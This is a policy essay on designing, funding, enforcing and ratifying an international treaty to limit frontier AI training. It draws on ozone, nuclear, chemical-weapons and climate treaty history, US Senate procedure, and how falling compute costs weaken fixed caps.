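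In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials cracked down on illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply. The cheating took about six years to expose but did little lasting harm, because ozone recovers over decades. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, six years of undetected frontier AI training could be fatal.

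AI also has few producers, but it lacks the other advantages. Frontier models have no substitute, and companies like OpenAI depend on them for revenue. The costs and benefits for governments differ even more. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an American government estimate from 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States therefore had good reason to cut CFCs whatever its rivals did, but few leaders believe their country would benefit from restricting AI alone.

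### What the treaty bodies cost

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for verification, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Its members refused to raise the budget even for inflation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a budget of €82.9 million and planned 210 inspections of chemical plants this year, according to its budget decision (OPCW, 2025). The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit in Geneva. Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that the convention's budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

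Companies spend far more on AI. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion, mostly in data centres and their equipment. The last column of the table shows how long they would take to spend each body's annual budget at that rate.

| Treaty body | Annual budget | Staff | Time the four companies take to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (IAEA) | €442 million | About 2,500 | 11 hours |
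| Chemical (OPCW) | €83 million | About 500 | 2 hours |
| Biological (support unit) | About $2 million | About 4 | 3 minutes |

Proposals for an AI agency seldom include a budget, but a rough calculation suggests that inspection would be affordable. If the agency employed 3,000 people, more than the IAEA does, and spent $300,000 a year on each, including travel and equipment, it would need $900 million a year. That is about 0.2% of what the four companies invested in 2025. An annual levy of $50 on each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, which can cost around $30,000 apiece, would cover it.

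The limits would cost far more than the inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and would mean giving up the benefits of more capable AI. If governments bought even a tenth of those 20 million chips from their owners at $30,000 each, they would pay $60 billion, more than ten times what donors have put into the ozone fund. If governments refused to compensate the owners, the owners would have more reason to fight the treaty.

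### When a large funder stops paying

Most treaty bodies charge members according to national income, so a few governments provide much of the money. The United States and China together must pay 45% of the IAEA's regular budget. Both have increasingly paid late, according to The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. By May 2026 members owed the agency €124.2 million, nearly a third of a year's dues (European Union, *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, 2026). In June its director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August (European Union, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). In 2023 he had similarly warned that he would soon be unable to pay salaries "or for the lights" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*).

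A member loses its vote in the agency only when it falls more than two years behind on its contributions. A government can therefore pay late every year without losing its vote, which leaves inspectors unsure whether they will keep their jobs through the year.

The chemical weapons inspectors are worse off. In November 2026 their organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year (The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The organisation used up its €8 million reserve and decided to pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons since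 President Assad fell in 2024. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has also halted its separate funding for finding and destroying such weapons.

The unpaid American share is about €14 million, which the United States could easily afford. Governments sometimes withhold dues to get their way. The United States owed the United Nations nearly $2.2 billion in January 2026, the month President Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international bodies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* reports that Grossi, who wants to be the next secretary-general, didn't find it "illogical" for Washington to withhold money from an institution whose direction it disliked. He added that the UN could not work effectively without American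 contributions.

An AI agency funded on the same scale would get almost half its income from the two governments it most needed to inspect. Its founders could reduce this danger by collecting several years' dues in advance, by having chipmakers pay the levy directly to the agency, or by treating long arrears as a treaty violation. They could also do without a common inspectorate. Under the American and Soviet missile treaties, each government sent its own inspectors to the other's bases, so neither could weaken the inspections it faced by withholding money from an agency.

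### From exposure to force

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main test of what happens to violators. It recognises five states as nuclear powers because they had tested a weapon before 1967. The other parties agree never to acquire one and to accept inspections, in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

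If a party breaks the inspection rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. Only the council can impose penalties on behalf of the whole UN, and each of the five recognised nuclear powers has a veto there. Governments can also act on their own. The table arranges the possible responses from mildest to harshest and adds an equivalent for AI.

| Response | Against a nuclear violator | Against an AI violator |
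|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A public finding by the IAEA's board | A public finding by AI inspectors |
| Loss of benefits | No more help with civilian nuclear technology | No access to other members' AI models and data centres |
| Sanctions | Limits on oil sales, banking and travel | The same |
| Denial of supplies | Export controls on centrifuge parts | Export controls on chips and the machines that make them |
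| Force | Air strikes on nuclear sites | Sabotage or air strikes on data centres |

**Iraq** went through almost all of these. Israel bombed its nuclear reactor in 1981, before it had started operating. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid made Saddam Hussein more determined and drove the work into secret sites. The programme stopped only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let inspectors search for weapons and destroy what they found. It was also under sweeping UN sanctions, which impoverished ordinary Iraqis for more than a decade. American officials made clear that they would keep the sanctions as long as Saddam stayed in power, so he had little to gain by cooperating fully. In 2003 the United States invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

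**North Korea** got the bomb anyway. When it threatened to leave the treaty in 1994, the Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. The administration instead agreed to provide fuel oil and two civilian reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection. The freeze lasted eight years, until the Americans accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the deal collapsed. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council tightened sanctions over the next decade, but China and Russia lost interest in enforcing them, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on violations.

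Defenders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty reply that North Korea didn't test a bomb until 21 years after joining, even though its government badly wanted one. The treaty didn't cause all of that delay, because North Korea let inspectors in only in 1992 and would have needed years to master the technology anyway. The eight-year freeze is better evidence. During the freeze, North Korea stopped work on two larger reactors that could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and it never finished them. The treaty had given the Americans a violation to complain about and something to bargain over, so it probably delayed North Korea by several years and kept its arsenal smaller.

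**Iran** shows that sanctions can win concessions and that a government can then waste them. In 2002 an opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant. American and European sanctions cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half in 2012, and in 2015 it agreed to give up about 98% of its enriched uranium and accept strict inspections in return for relief. The deal let the other parties restore UN sanctions without risking a veto. The United States left in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then broke the deal's limits one after another. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in violation of its obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

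The bombing destroyed buildings, but it also ended inspections at the bombed sites. Iran has not let inspectors back into them since (The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*). The IAEA can no longer account for 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and it does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is (JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*). If enriched further, the uranium would be enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. Iran, Russia and China replied in November that full inspections could resume only once the attacks and threats ended (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

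In June 2026, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that offers a way out. Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under the agency's supervision, and the United States would end all its sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. But they left the timetable for later, as the wording in PBS's *What's in the agreement to end the U.S. war in Iran* shows, and by November the talks were deadlocked.

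Penalties seem to work best when the violator can undo the violation and be sure the penalties will then end. An AI treaty could copy the Iran deal's rule that no veto could block the return of sanctions, and add a rule that sanctions end automatically once inspectors are satisfied. Military force has worked less well, though it might work better against AI than against uranium. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips that are hard to replace, but not a model that somebody had already copied elsewhere.

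The nuclear regime also survived a failure when North Korea built a bomb. The world became more dangerous, but other governments could still deter North Korea from using it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the treaty's supporters believe, enforcement would have to stop a violator before it finished building one.

### Chips as leverage

Cutting off a violator's supply of chips is the penalty that suits AI best. Data centres without new chips fall further behind every year, and because so few countries supply them, a handful of governments could impose this penalty quickly, without the Security Council. The MIRI draft relies on export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, alongside sanctions and visa bans. Members could also offer chips for permitted uses to states that join, much as the ozone treaty combined its trade ban with a fund.

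Smuggling is the main evidence against it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A developer with 140,000 H100s in one place could within three months reach even the loosest cap that researchers have proposed.

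Those smugglers, however, were supplying a country whose government had no reason to stop them. Under a treaty that China had joined, Chinese customs officers would be looking for the same chips, and factories would report where each one went. Smuggling a few thousand chips to one buyer is also much easier than smuggling the hundreds of thousands that a frontier data centre uses. Smuggling would weaken this penalty against third countries, but the penalty would probably still keep most of them far from the frontier.

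The threat of a cut-off is much weaker against the two states that matter most, China and the United States. A cut-off would hurt China less every year as its own factories improve. Nobody could easily impose one on the United States, because its companies design most of the chips and Taiwan depends on its military protection. China could withhold minerals, but that would mainly slow American chip production and do little to stop chips already in data centres. If either great power broke the treaty, the main penalty would be that the other resumed its own training.

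### Promises without penalties

Sceptics say that a state should never give up a source of power in return for a promise, and they most often cite Ukraine. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and sent the warheads to Russia. It also received reactor fuel and American money.

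The memorandum named no penalty for breaking these promises. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight for Ukraine. If anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the signatories only had to seek action from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, and in any other dispute they only had to consult. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and ignored Ukraine's request for consultations, then launched a full invasion in 2022. Western governments have since given Ukraine large amounts of aid and imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, but the memorandum did not oblige them to.

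Ukraine's case is a good argument against trusting written assurances, but a weaker one against a treaty between the United States and China, because each could respond to a violation in kind. Ukraine handed its warheads to the country that later attacked it and couldn't get them back. Under an AI treaty, each government would keep its chips and engineers at home and could start training again if the other cheated. This threat would be credible because the injured side would lose nothing by carrying it out, apart from facing the danger of the race itself. But it would also make the treaty fragile, since a false alarm could set both sides racing. Smaller states would get little protection from this threat, because they have no frontier training to resume.

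### What studies of treaties have found

Single cases can support almost any view of treaties. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to combine the evidence. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, according to Steven Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. They then pooled the results of the 82 better studies.

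Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, the sea and security mostly did not. Of the treaty features the team compared that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to improve results in those weaker fields. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included comparisons by field and by strength of enforcement, so the team did not go looking for this pattern after seeing the data. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* draws the lesson for policymakers that enforcement could make environmental and other treaties more effective.

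The finding has limits. Governments choose which treaties to join, so a study may mistake the effect of that choice for the effect of the treaty. The 224 studies cover a tiny and uneven share of more than 250,000 treaties, and pooling them combines outcomes as different as trade flows and torture. An average also hides exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for governments' choices about which treaties to join in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and still found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

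Scholars also disagree about how much compliance depends on punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article that states comply with most treaties only because the treaties require little, and that a treaty demanding real sacrifice needs serious penalties. Abram and Antonia Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), argued that states break treaties mainly because the text is unclear or they lack the means to comply, so help works better than threats. The ozone treaty used both approaches. For AI, the argument for penalties seems stronger, because the United States and China have ample means to comply and strong reasons not to.

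Even so, the results from Hoffman and colleagues don't show that adding penalties to a draft treaty will make it effective. Governments may accept strong enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply. If so, a penalty clause is partly a sign that the bargain was already sound, and negotiators who forced one into a weak bargain might only lose signatories.

### The danger of a body that is too strong

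Some opponents fear an effective regime more than a weak one. An agency that could locate every large group of chips, search buildings, question researchers and switch off data centres would have great power over the economy. Whoever controlled it could use that power to spy on rivals, favour certain companies or keep the best AI for a few governments. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argues that the world might need extremely thorough surveillance to survive some technologies, but admits that the same surveillance could help a tyranny last. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course creates more.

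Officials have misused such powers before, as when American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections to spy on Iraq. In 2005, an inquiry led by Paul Volcker found that more than 2,000 companies had made illegal payments to Saddam Hussein's government through the UN program that supervised Iraq's oil sales under sanctions. Officials who decided which companies could use AI chips would face similar temptations.

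But no existing arms control body is close to a tyranny. The IAEA cannot arrest anyone or use military force, and in 2026 it was barely sure it could pay its staff. Governments carry out the punishments, and they already have armies and police they could abuse. The risk of tyranny would depend largely on how far the rules reached. A treaty that covered a few hundred large data centres would hardly affect most people. The MIRI draft's ban on research would reach much further, and so would inspections of small clusters.

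Negotiators could limit the danger by separating powers. Inspectors would report what they found but could not punish anyone, and the governments that decided on penalties would have no say in the inspectors' reports. Companies could appeal to a court against an order to switch off their chips. The agency would have no right to train its own models, and its search powers would lapse after a fixed number of years unless the parties renewed them. Each safeguard has drawbacks. An appeal, for example, takes time, and a hidden cluster might need only weeks to train a prohibited model. The court could let inspectors switch the chips off first and then hear the appeal within days.

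## Getting the treaty ratified and into force

After delegates sign a treaty with limits, inspectors and penalties, each government has to win approval for it at home. Approval is probably hardest to get in the United States. A president can negotiate and sign a treaty alone, but can ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators present and voting consent. If all 100 vote, that takes 67, so 34 senators can block the treaty.

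The treaty goes first to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which can decline to act on it. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that treaties, unlike bills, stay before the Senate when a Congress ends. A treaty can therefore sit in committee for decades. If it reaches the floor, senators can attach conditions by a simple majority. The president must accept these conditions or give up on ratifying the treaty (Mulligan, *International Law and Agreements*, 2023). A condition that changes American obligations also needs the other side's agreement. A simple majority could therefore block an AI treaty without voting it down, for example by adding an exemption for military data centres that China then refuses to accept.

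### How past treaties fared

The Senate has voted on most of the treaties that people cite as precedents for AI. The table also includes the Kigali Amendment, which extends the ozone treaty to refrigerants that warm the climate.

| Treaty | Year of vote | For | Against | President at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 1963 | 80 | 19 | Kennedy, Democrat |
| Non-Proliferation | 1969 | 83 | 15 | Nixon, Republican |
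| Montreal Protocol | 1988 | 83 | 0 | Reagan, Republican |
| Intermediate-range missiles | 1988 | 93 | 5 | Reagan, Republican |
| Chemical Weapons | 1997 | 74 | 26 | Clinton, Democrat |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1999 | 48 | 51 | Clinton, Democrat |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2010 | 71 | 26 | Obama, Democrat |
| Kigali Amendment | 2022 | 69 | 27 | Biden, Democrat |

The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. The only treaty to fail was the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits the underground nuclear explosions that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed.

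In Arms Control Wonk's *Treaty Math* (2009), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon attributed the difference to party leaders. He wrote that no arms control treaty had passed when the minority leader sided with its firmest opponents. His best evidence is Trent Lott, who led the Senate's Republicans (by then the majority) during both votes under Clinton. The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty after Lott bargained over conditions and accepted it, but rejected the test ban, which he opposed.

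New START broke the pattern a year after Krepon wrote. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, voted no, but 13 Republicans voted yes, as KUNC's *In Win for Obama, New START Clears Senate* (2010) reports. Obama's team had approached them one at a time and promised $84 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, according to Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* (2010). So a president can overcome a hostile leader's opposition by making concessions. But New START required little of the United States, since it used familiar inspection methods and left missile defence alone, and an AI treaty would require much more.

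The test ban's supporters also lost control of the timetable. Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999) describes how the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, refused to act on the treaty for two years. When Democrats threatened to hold up other business, Lott, who knew he had the votes to defeat the treaty, offered them a vote within 12 days, and they accepted. Congress held three days of hearings, compared with 23 days in committee for the intermediate-range missile treaty, and each party's leaders could propose only one amendment. Clinton soon asked for a delay, and 62 senators said they preferred one. But changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators, and a few conservatives refused.

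Supporters of the chemical weapons treaty had been just as unsure of their votes in September 1996. They postponed the vote until after the presidential election and won the following April, with nearly 30 conditions attached (Woolf, 2015, *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*). More time might not have saved the test ban, though, because its opponents had substantive objections. They argued that other countries might hide small explosions, that American warheads might become unreliable without tests, and that the ban would last for ever.

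Senators would ask similar questions about AI, such as whether China could hide a data centre and whether the United States would still be strong if it did. If they doubted the answers, they might delay the treaty rather than reject it. In 1976 President Ford submitted a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but many senators doubted that seismometers could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The Senate put off its vote until negotiators finished adding on-site measurement in 1990. Since most tools for checking AI chips are still immature, a similar delay seems at least as likely as a defeat.

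Presidents have usually won support for treaties by promising to keep the country strong. Clinton promised to keep the country able to resume nuclear tests, and a president with an AI treaty might promise to keep data centres ready to restart training and to spend more on spying on Chinese ones. Beijing could read the promise about data centres as preparation to break the treaty. Involving senators early has fewer drawbacks. Krepon notes that the American delegation to the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 included the Senate leaders of both parties.

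### The Senate from January 2027

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and Republicans 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). If all 100 senators voted and every Democrat supported a treaty, it would need 11 Republican votes, a quarter of the party's senators. Past votes give some idea of whether it would get them. If Republicans split as they did on New START (13 of 42 in favour), about 14 would vote yes and the treaty would pass. With the split on the test ban (4 of 54), only about three would, leaving the treaty eight votes short.

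Absences help, because the rule counts only senators who vote. If six Republicans stayed away, the treaty would need 63 of 94 votes, and seven Republicans would be enough. But it is optimistic to assume that Democrats would be united, because some will worry about China or about employers in their states.

The president's party may matter as much as the Senate's. In the table, every treaty voted on under a Republican president got at least 83 votes, and none under a Democrat got more than 80. (START II, an earlier nuclear treaty, is an exception, with 87 votes under Clinton.) A Democratic administration produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Nixon asked for the Senate's consent soon after taking office and got it within weeks, according to the editors' notes to *National Security Decision Memorandum 6* (Kissinger, 1969). Only four Republicans and one Democrat opposed Reagan's missile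 treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate Ratifies INF; Dole and Byrd to Fly to Moscow*. This is probably because most Democrats vote for arms control whoever is president, while Republicans are more willing to trust a Republican president.

The new Senate might therefore approve a treaty fairly comfortably if President Trump signed it, but the same text signed by a Democrat in 2029 might not pass so easily. The difficulty is that Trump would have to want such a treaty.

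### Ways around the two-thirds rule

Most American agreements with other countries don't go through this process. From 1939 to 1989 the United States made 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. An executive agreement binds the country under international law just as a treaty does, but doesn't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

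One kind is approved by an ordinary law passed by both houses. The North American Free Trade Agreement and the five-year limit on missile launchers that Nixon agreed with the Soviet Union in 1972 were both approved this way. Ending debate on a bill in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans, rather than the 11 they would need for a treaty. For trade deals, Congress has sometimes passed a law in advance that guarantees a vote without a filibuster. It could do the same for AI, although that law would also need 60 votes.

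Senators would probably object to bypassing the treaty process. When they approved several arms treaties, they declared that they would consider any militarily significant limit on American forces or armaments only as a treaty. A 1961 law, however, generally allows such limits if Congress approves them by statute. Lawyers could argue about whether a training run counts as an armament. Courts might never settle the question, because a federal appeals court held, in a challenge to the North American Free Trade Agreement, that judges should not decide which form an agreement must take.

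A president can also make an agreement on presidential authority alone, as Nixon did to end American participation in the Vietnam War in 1973. A president could use such an agreement to promise that the Pentagon would train no frontier models, but it would create no new power over OpenAI or Google.

The United States and China could instead pass matching laws without signing a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union informally observed arms limits in a similar way during the Cold War. Both pledged to observe the 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests long before it took effect, and Reagan opposed the SALT II missile treaty of 1979 but promised for years not to undercut its main limits. With AI, it would be hard to check that the laws matched in practice, because neither country's inspectors would have a right to enter the other's data centres.

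| Route | Approval in Washington | What it can bind | How a successor can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | The country, and companies if Congress passes a law to carry it out | Presidents have withdrawn alone, though scholars dispute their right to |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A House majority and usually 60 senators | The country and, through the same law, companies | A president may be able to withdraw alone unless the law forbids it, but only Congress can repeal the law |
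| President's own agreement | None | The federal government, and companies only under existing powers | The next president can end it alone |
| Parallel national laws | The same as for any law | Companies at home, with no duty to China | Congress can repeal the law |

The route through both houses looks the most promising for AI. A limit on training needs a domestic law anyway, and Congress could use the same law to approve the agreement and give officials power over companies. That would avoid the delay that followed the chemical weapons treaty. It might also make the agreement harder to leave. In 2018 the Justice Department advised that a president could leave the free trade agreement without Congress because the law approving it did not restrict withdrawal. No court tested this advice, but it implies that Congress could write such a restriction.

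### Approval in China and Europe

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. It follows the Communist Party's leaders, so its vote would be a formality once they had decided, but they might not choose to ratify. China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1996 and has never ratified it, and the United States' failure to ratify gives China an easy excuse.

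National ministers conclude treaties on the European Union's behalf, usually after the European Parliament consents. If a treaty also covers powers that member states have kept, such as national security, each of the 27 normally has to ratify it as well. An AI treaty would probably cover such powers, so one reluctant national parliament could delay it for years.

### Kyoto and the test ban

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The resolution opposed any climate treaty that required emissions cuts from rich countries unless developing countries accepted commitments over the same period. That December, negotiators in Kyoto adopted a protocol that required cuts from rich countries only. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

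Without US ratification, Russia could block the Kyoto Protocol. To enter into force, the protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%, so without both countries the others could reach only 47%. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005 without the United States.

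This is partly reassuring for AI, because a treaty that limited China as strictly as the United States would pass the test that Kyoto failed. Before the talks, supporters could ask the Senate for a resolution setting out terms it would accept. American negotiators would then know how far they could go, but the resolution would also reveal those limits to China's negotiators.

The drafters of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty made a different mistake. They required 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors and had taken part in the talks, to ratify the treaty before it took effect. India, one of the 44, had already said it would not sign. Woolf reports that 36 of the 44 had ratified by 2015. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and the treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

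The drafters included the clause because a ban that left out a country able to build a bomb might have seemed pointless to its rivals. But the clause also gave each of the 44 countries, including North Korea, a veto.

The test ban has done some good even though it has not entered into force. Its organisation built most of a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected North Korea's explosions, and no other country openly tested in the 25 years after 1998. An AI treaty that never entered into force would do less good, because countries with large arsenals and decades of test data could stop testing and lose little, whereas an AI developer that stops training expects to fall behind.

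### What Paris gave up

The Paris Agreement on climate change took effect on 4 November 2016, less than 11 months after governments adopted it. It required ratification by 55 parties that produced 55% of global emissions. Presidents Obama and Xi brought the United States and China into the agreement on the same day that September, which added almost 40% of global emissions to the total.

Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive agreement, without asking the Senate. His lawyers could defend this because the Paris Agreement required so little that was new. Each state must submit a target for its emissions and report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. Hours before the adoption, American officials found that one clause required rich countries to take on economy-wide targets, and they got the French hosts to change its "shall" to "should". Harvard International Review's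 *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* credits the freedom to choose targets with attracting states that Kyoto's negotiated targets had put off. The article also notes that governments can promise too little or miss their targets and face only criticism. Bypassing the Senate also made it easy for a later president to leave the agreement, and Trump has left it twice.

An AI treaty modelled on the Paris Agreement would let each government choose its own cap on training. The United States and China could each set a cap above anything their companies planned to do, and the race would continue. The design would work better for some preparatory duties. States could accept a binding duty to declare their largest data centres and admit inspectors while still negotiating the cap, and a US president could perhaps join on existing authority if no company had to change its behaviour.

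### Choices for an AI treaty

The drafters would have to decide whose ratification brings the treaty into force. The 1963 test ban is a good model because it took effect once its three original signatories had all deposited their ratifications, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. An AI treaty could require ratification by only the United States and China, which already have a veto in practice. The two could deposit their ratifications on the same day, as they did for the Paris Agreement, so that neither is left exposed while the other's legislature debates.

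If only two governments ratified, each might still worry that chips and data centres would move to other countries. The Montreal Protocol offers a way to bring in more states without naming them. It could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals, as President Reagan noted in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988). An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states that together host, say, 90% of frontier chips. As Kyoto showed, a high percentage can unintentionally give a country a veto, so drafters would need to work out in advance which countries could block entry into force at each percentage.

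Taiwan is a special problem because its factories make most of the advanced chips, but China would never accept it as a state party. Other international bodies have worked around this. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under an arrangement that involves the United States.

States could also agree to apply the treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as the Vienna Convention allows, and a state could stop by announcing that it won't join. Mulligan notes that the United States and Cuba have done this with a sea boundary treaty that went to the Senate in 1978, renewing the arrangement every two years. For AI, a provisional freeze on the largest training runs seems close to essential. Otherwise companies would rush to finish their biggest models between signing and ratification, and at the recent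 rate the largest data centre would grow about elevenfold in a two-year wait. But a president could impose the freeze only with powers that Congress had already granted, and senators might resent being asked to approve limits already in place.

Finally, negotiators have to decide which changes to the treaty will need another ratification. The parties to the ozone treaty can tighten existing limits without one, but they need one to add new substances. When they added new refrigerants in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, each state had to ratify again, and the United States took until 2022, as Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase-out of HFCs* reports. In an AI treaty, the parties should be able to change the compute threshold without another ratification, because it would have to fall as algorithms improved, while a ban on a new kind of research could require one.

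In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about a pesticide, that later decisions by the ozone treaty's parties were not law that American courts could enforce. Later changes to an AI treaty's cap could face the same problem. Congress could avoid it by approving a range in advance, for instance any cap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and ordering the regulator to adopt whatever figure within it the United States and China agreed on. A cap outside the range would need a new vote. A wide range would let the treaty last longer, but senators would have to approve the strictest cap in it from the start.

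## Keeping a slowdown in place for years

Even after a treaty takes effect, the pressure to relax its limits would grow every year. People would notice what they were missing, such as drugs that a better model might have discovered, but they couldn't see any disaster the treaty had prevented. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars correcting software that might misread the new date. Little went wrong, and many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger. After five years without a disaster, opponents of an AI treaty could make the same argument.

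A new government can also withdraw from an agreement its predecessor joined. The United States left the Paris climate agreement under President Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again when Trump returned to office. To last ten years, an AI treaty signed in 2027 would have to survive three American presidential elections and probably a change of leader in China, where Xi Jinping is 73.

Better algorithms would also keep weakening any cap on computing power.

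### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a cap of C operations lets developers train a model that would have taken this many operations at the start:

C × gᵗ

If g is 3, the estimate that MIRI's researchers cite, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would after a little over four years allow a model that takes 10²⁶ today. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese outlet IT之家. Developers could therefore legally train something like a leading model of 2026 by then, unless the parties cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

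Kaplan's figure is also bad news for the FRONTIER Act. Its 10²⁶ threshold, in the July version, would miss most of those Claude models.

The cost of running models is falling even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after AI first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later.

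The table applies these rates to an initial cost of $1 million. The last column uses the threefold fall in the computing needed for training.

| Years later | Running cost, falling 13-fold a year | Running cost, falling 4.7-fold a year | Training cost, falling threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77,000 | $213,000 | $333,000 |
| 3 | $455 | $9,600 | $37,000 |
| 5 | $3 | $440 | $4,100 |

These rates are all approximate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of ability. Some of the fall in price may come from companies selling below cost to win customers.

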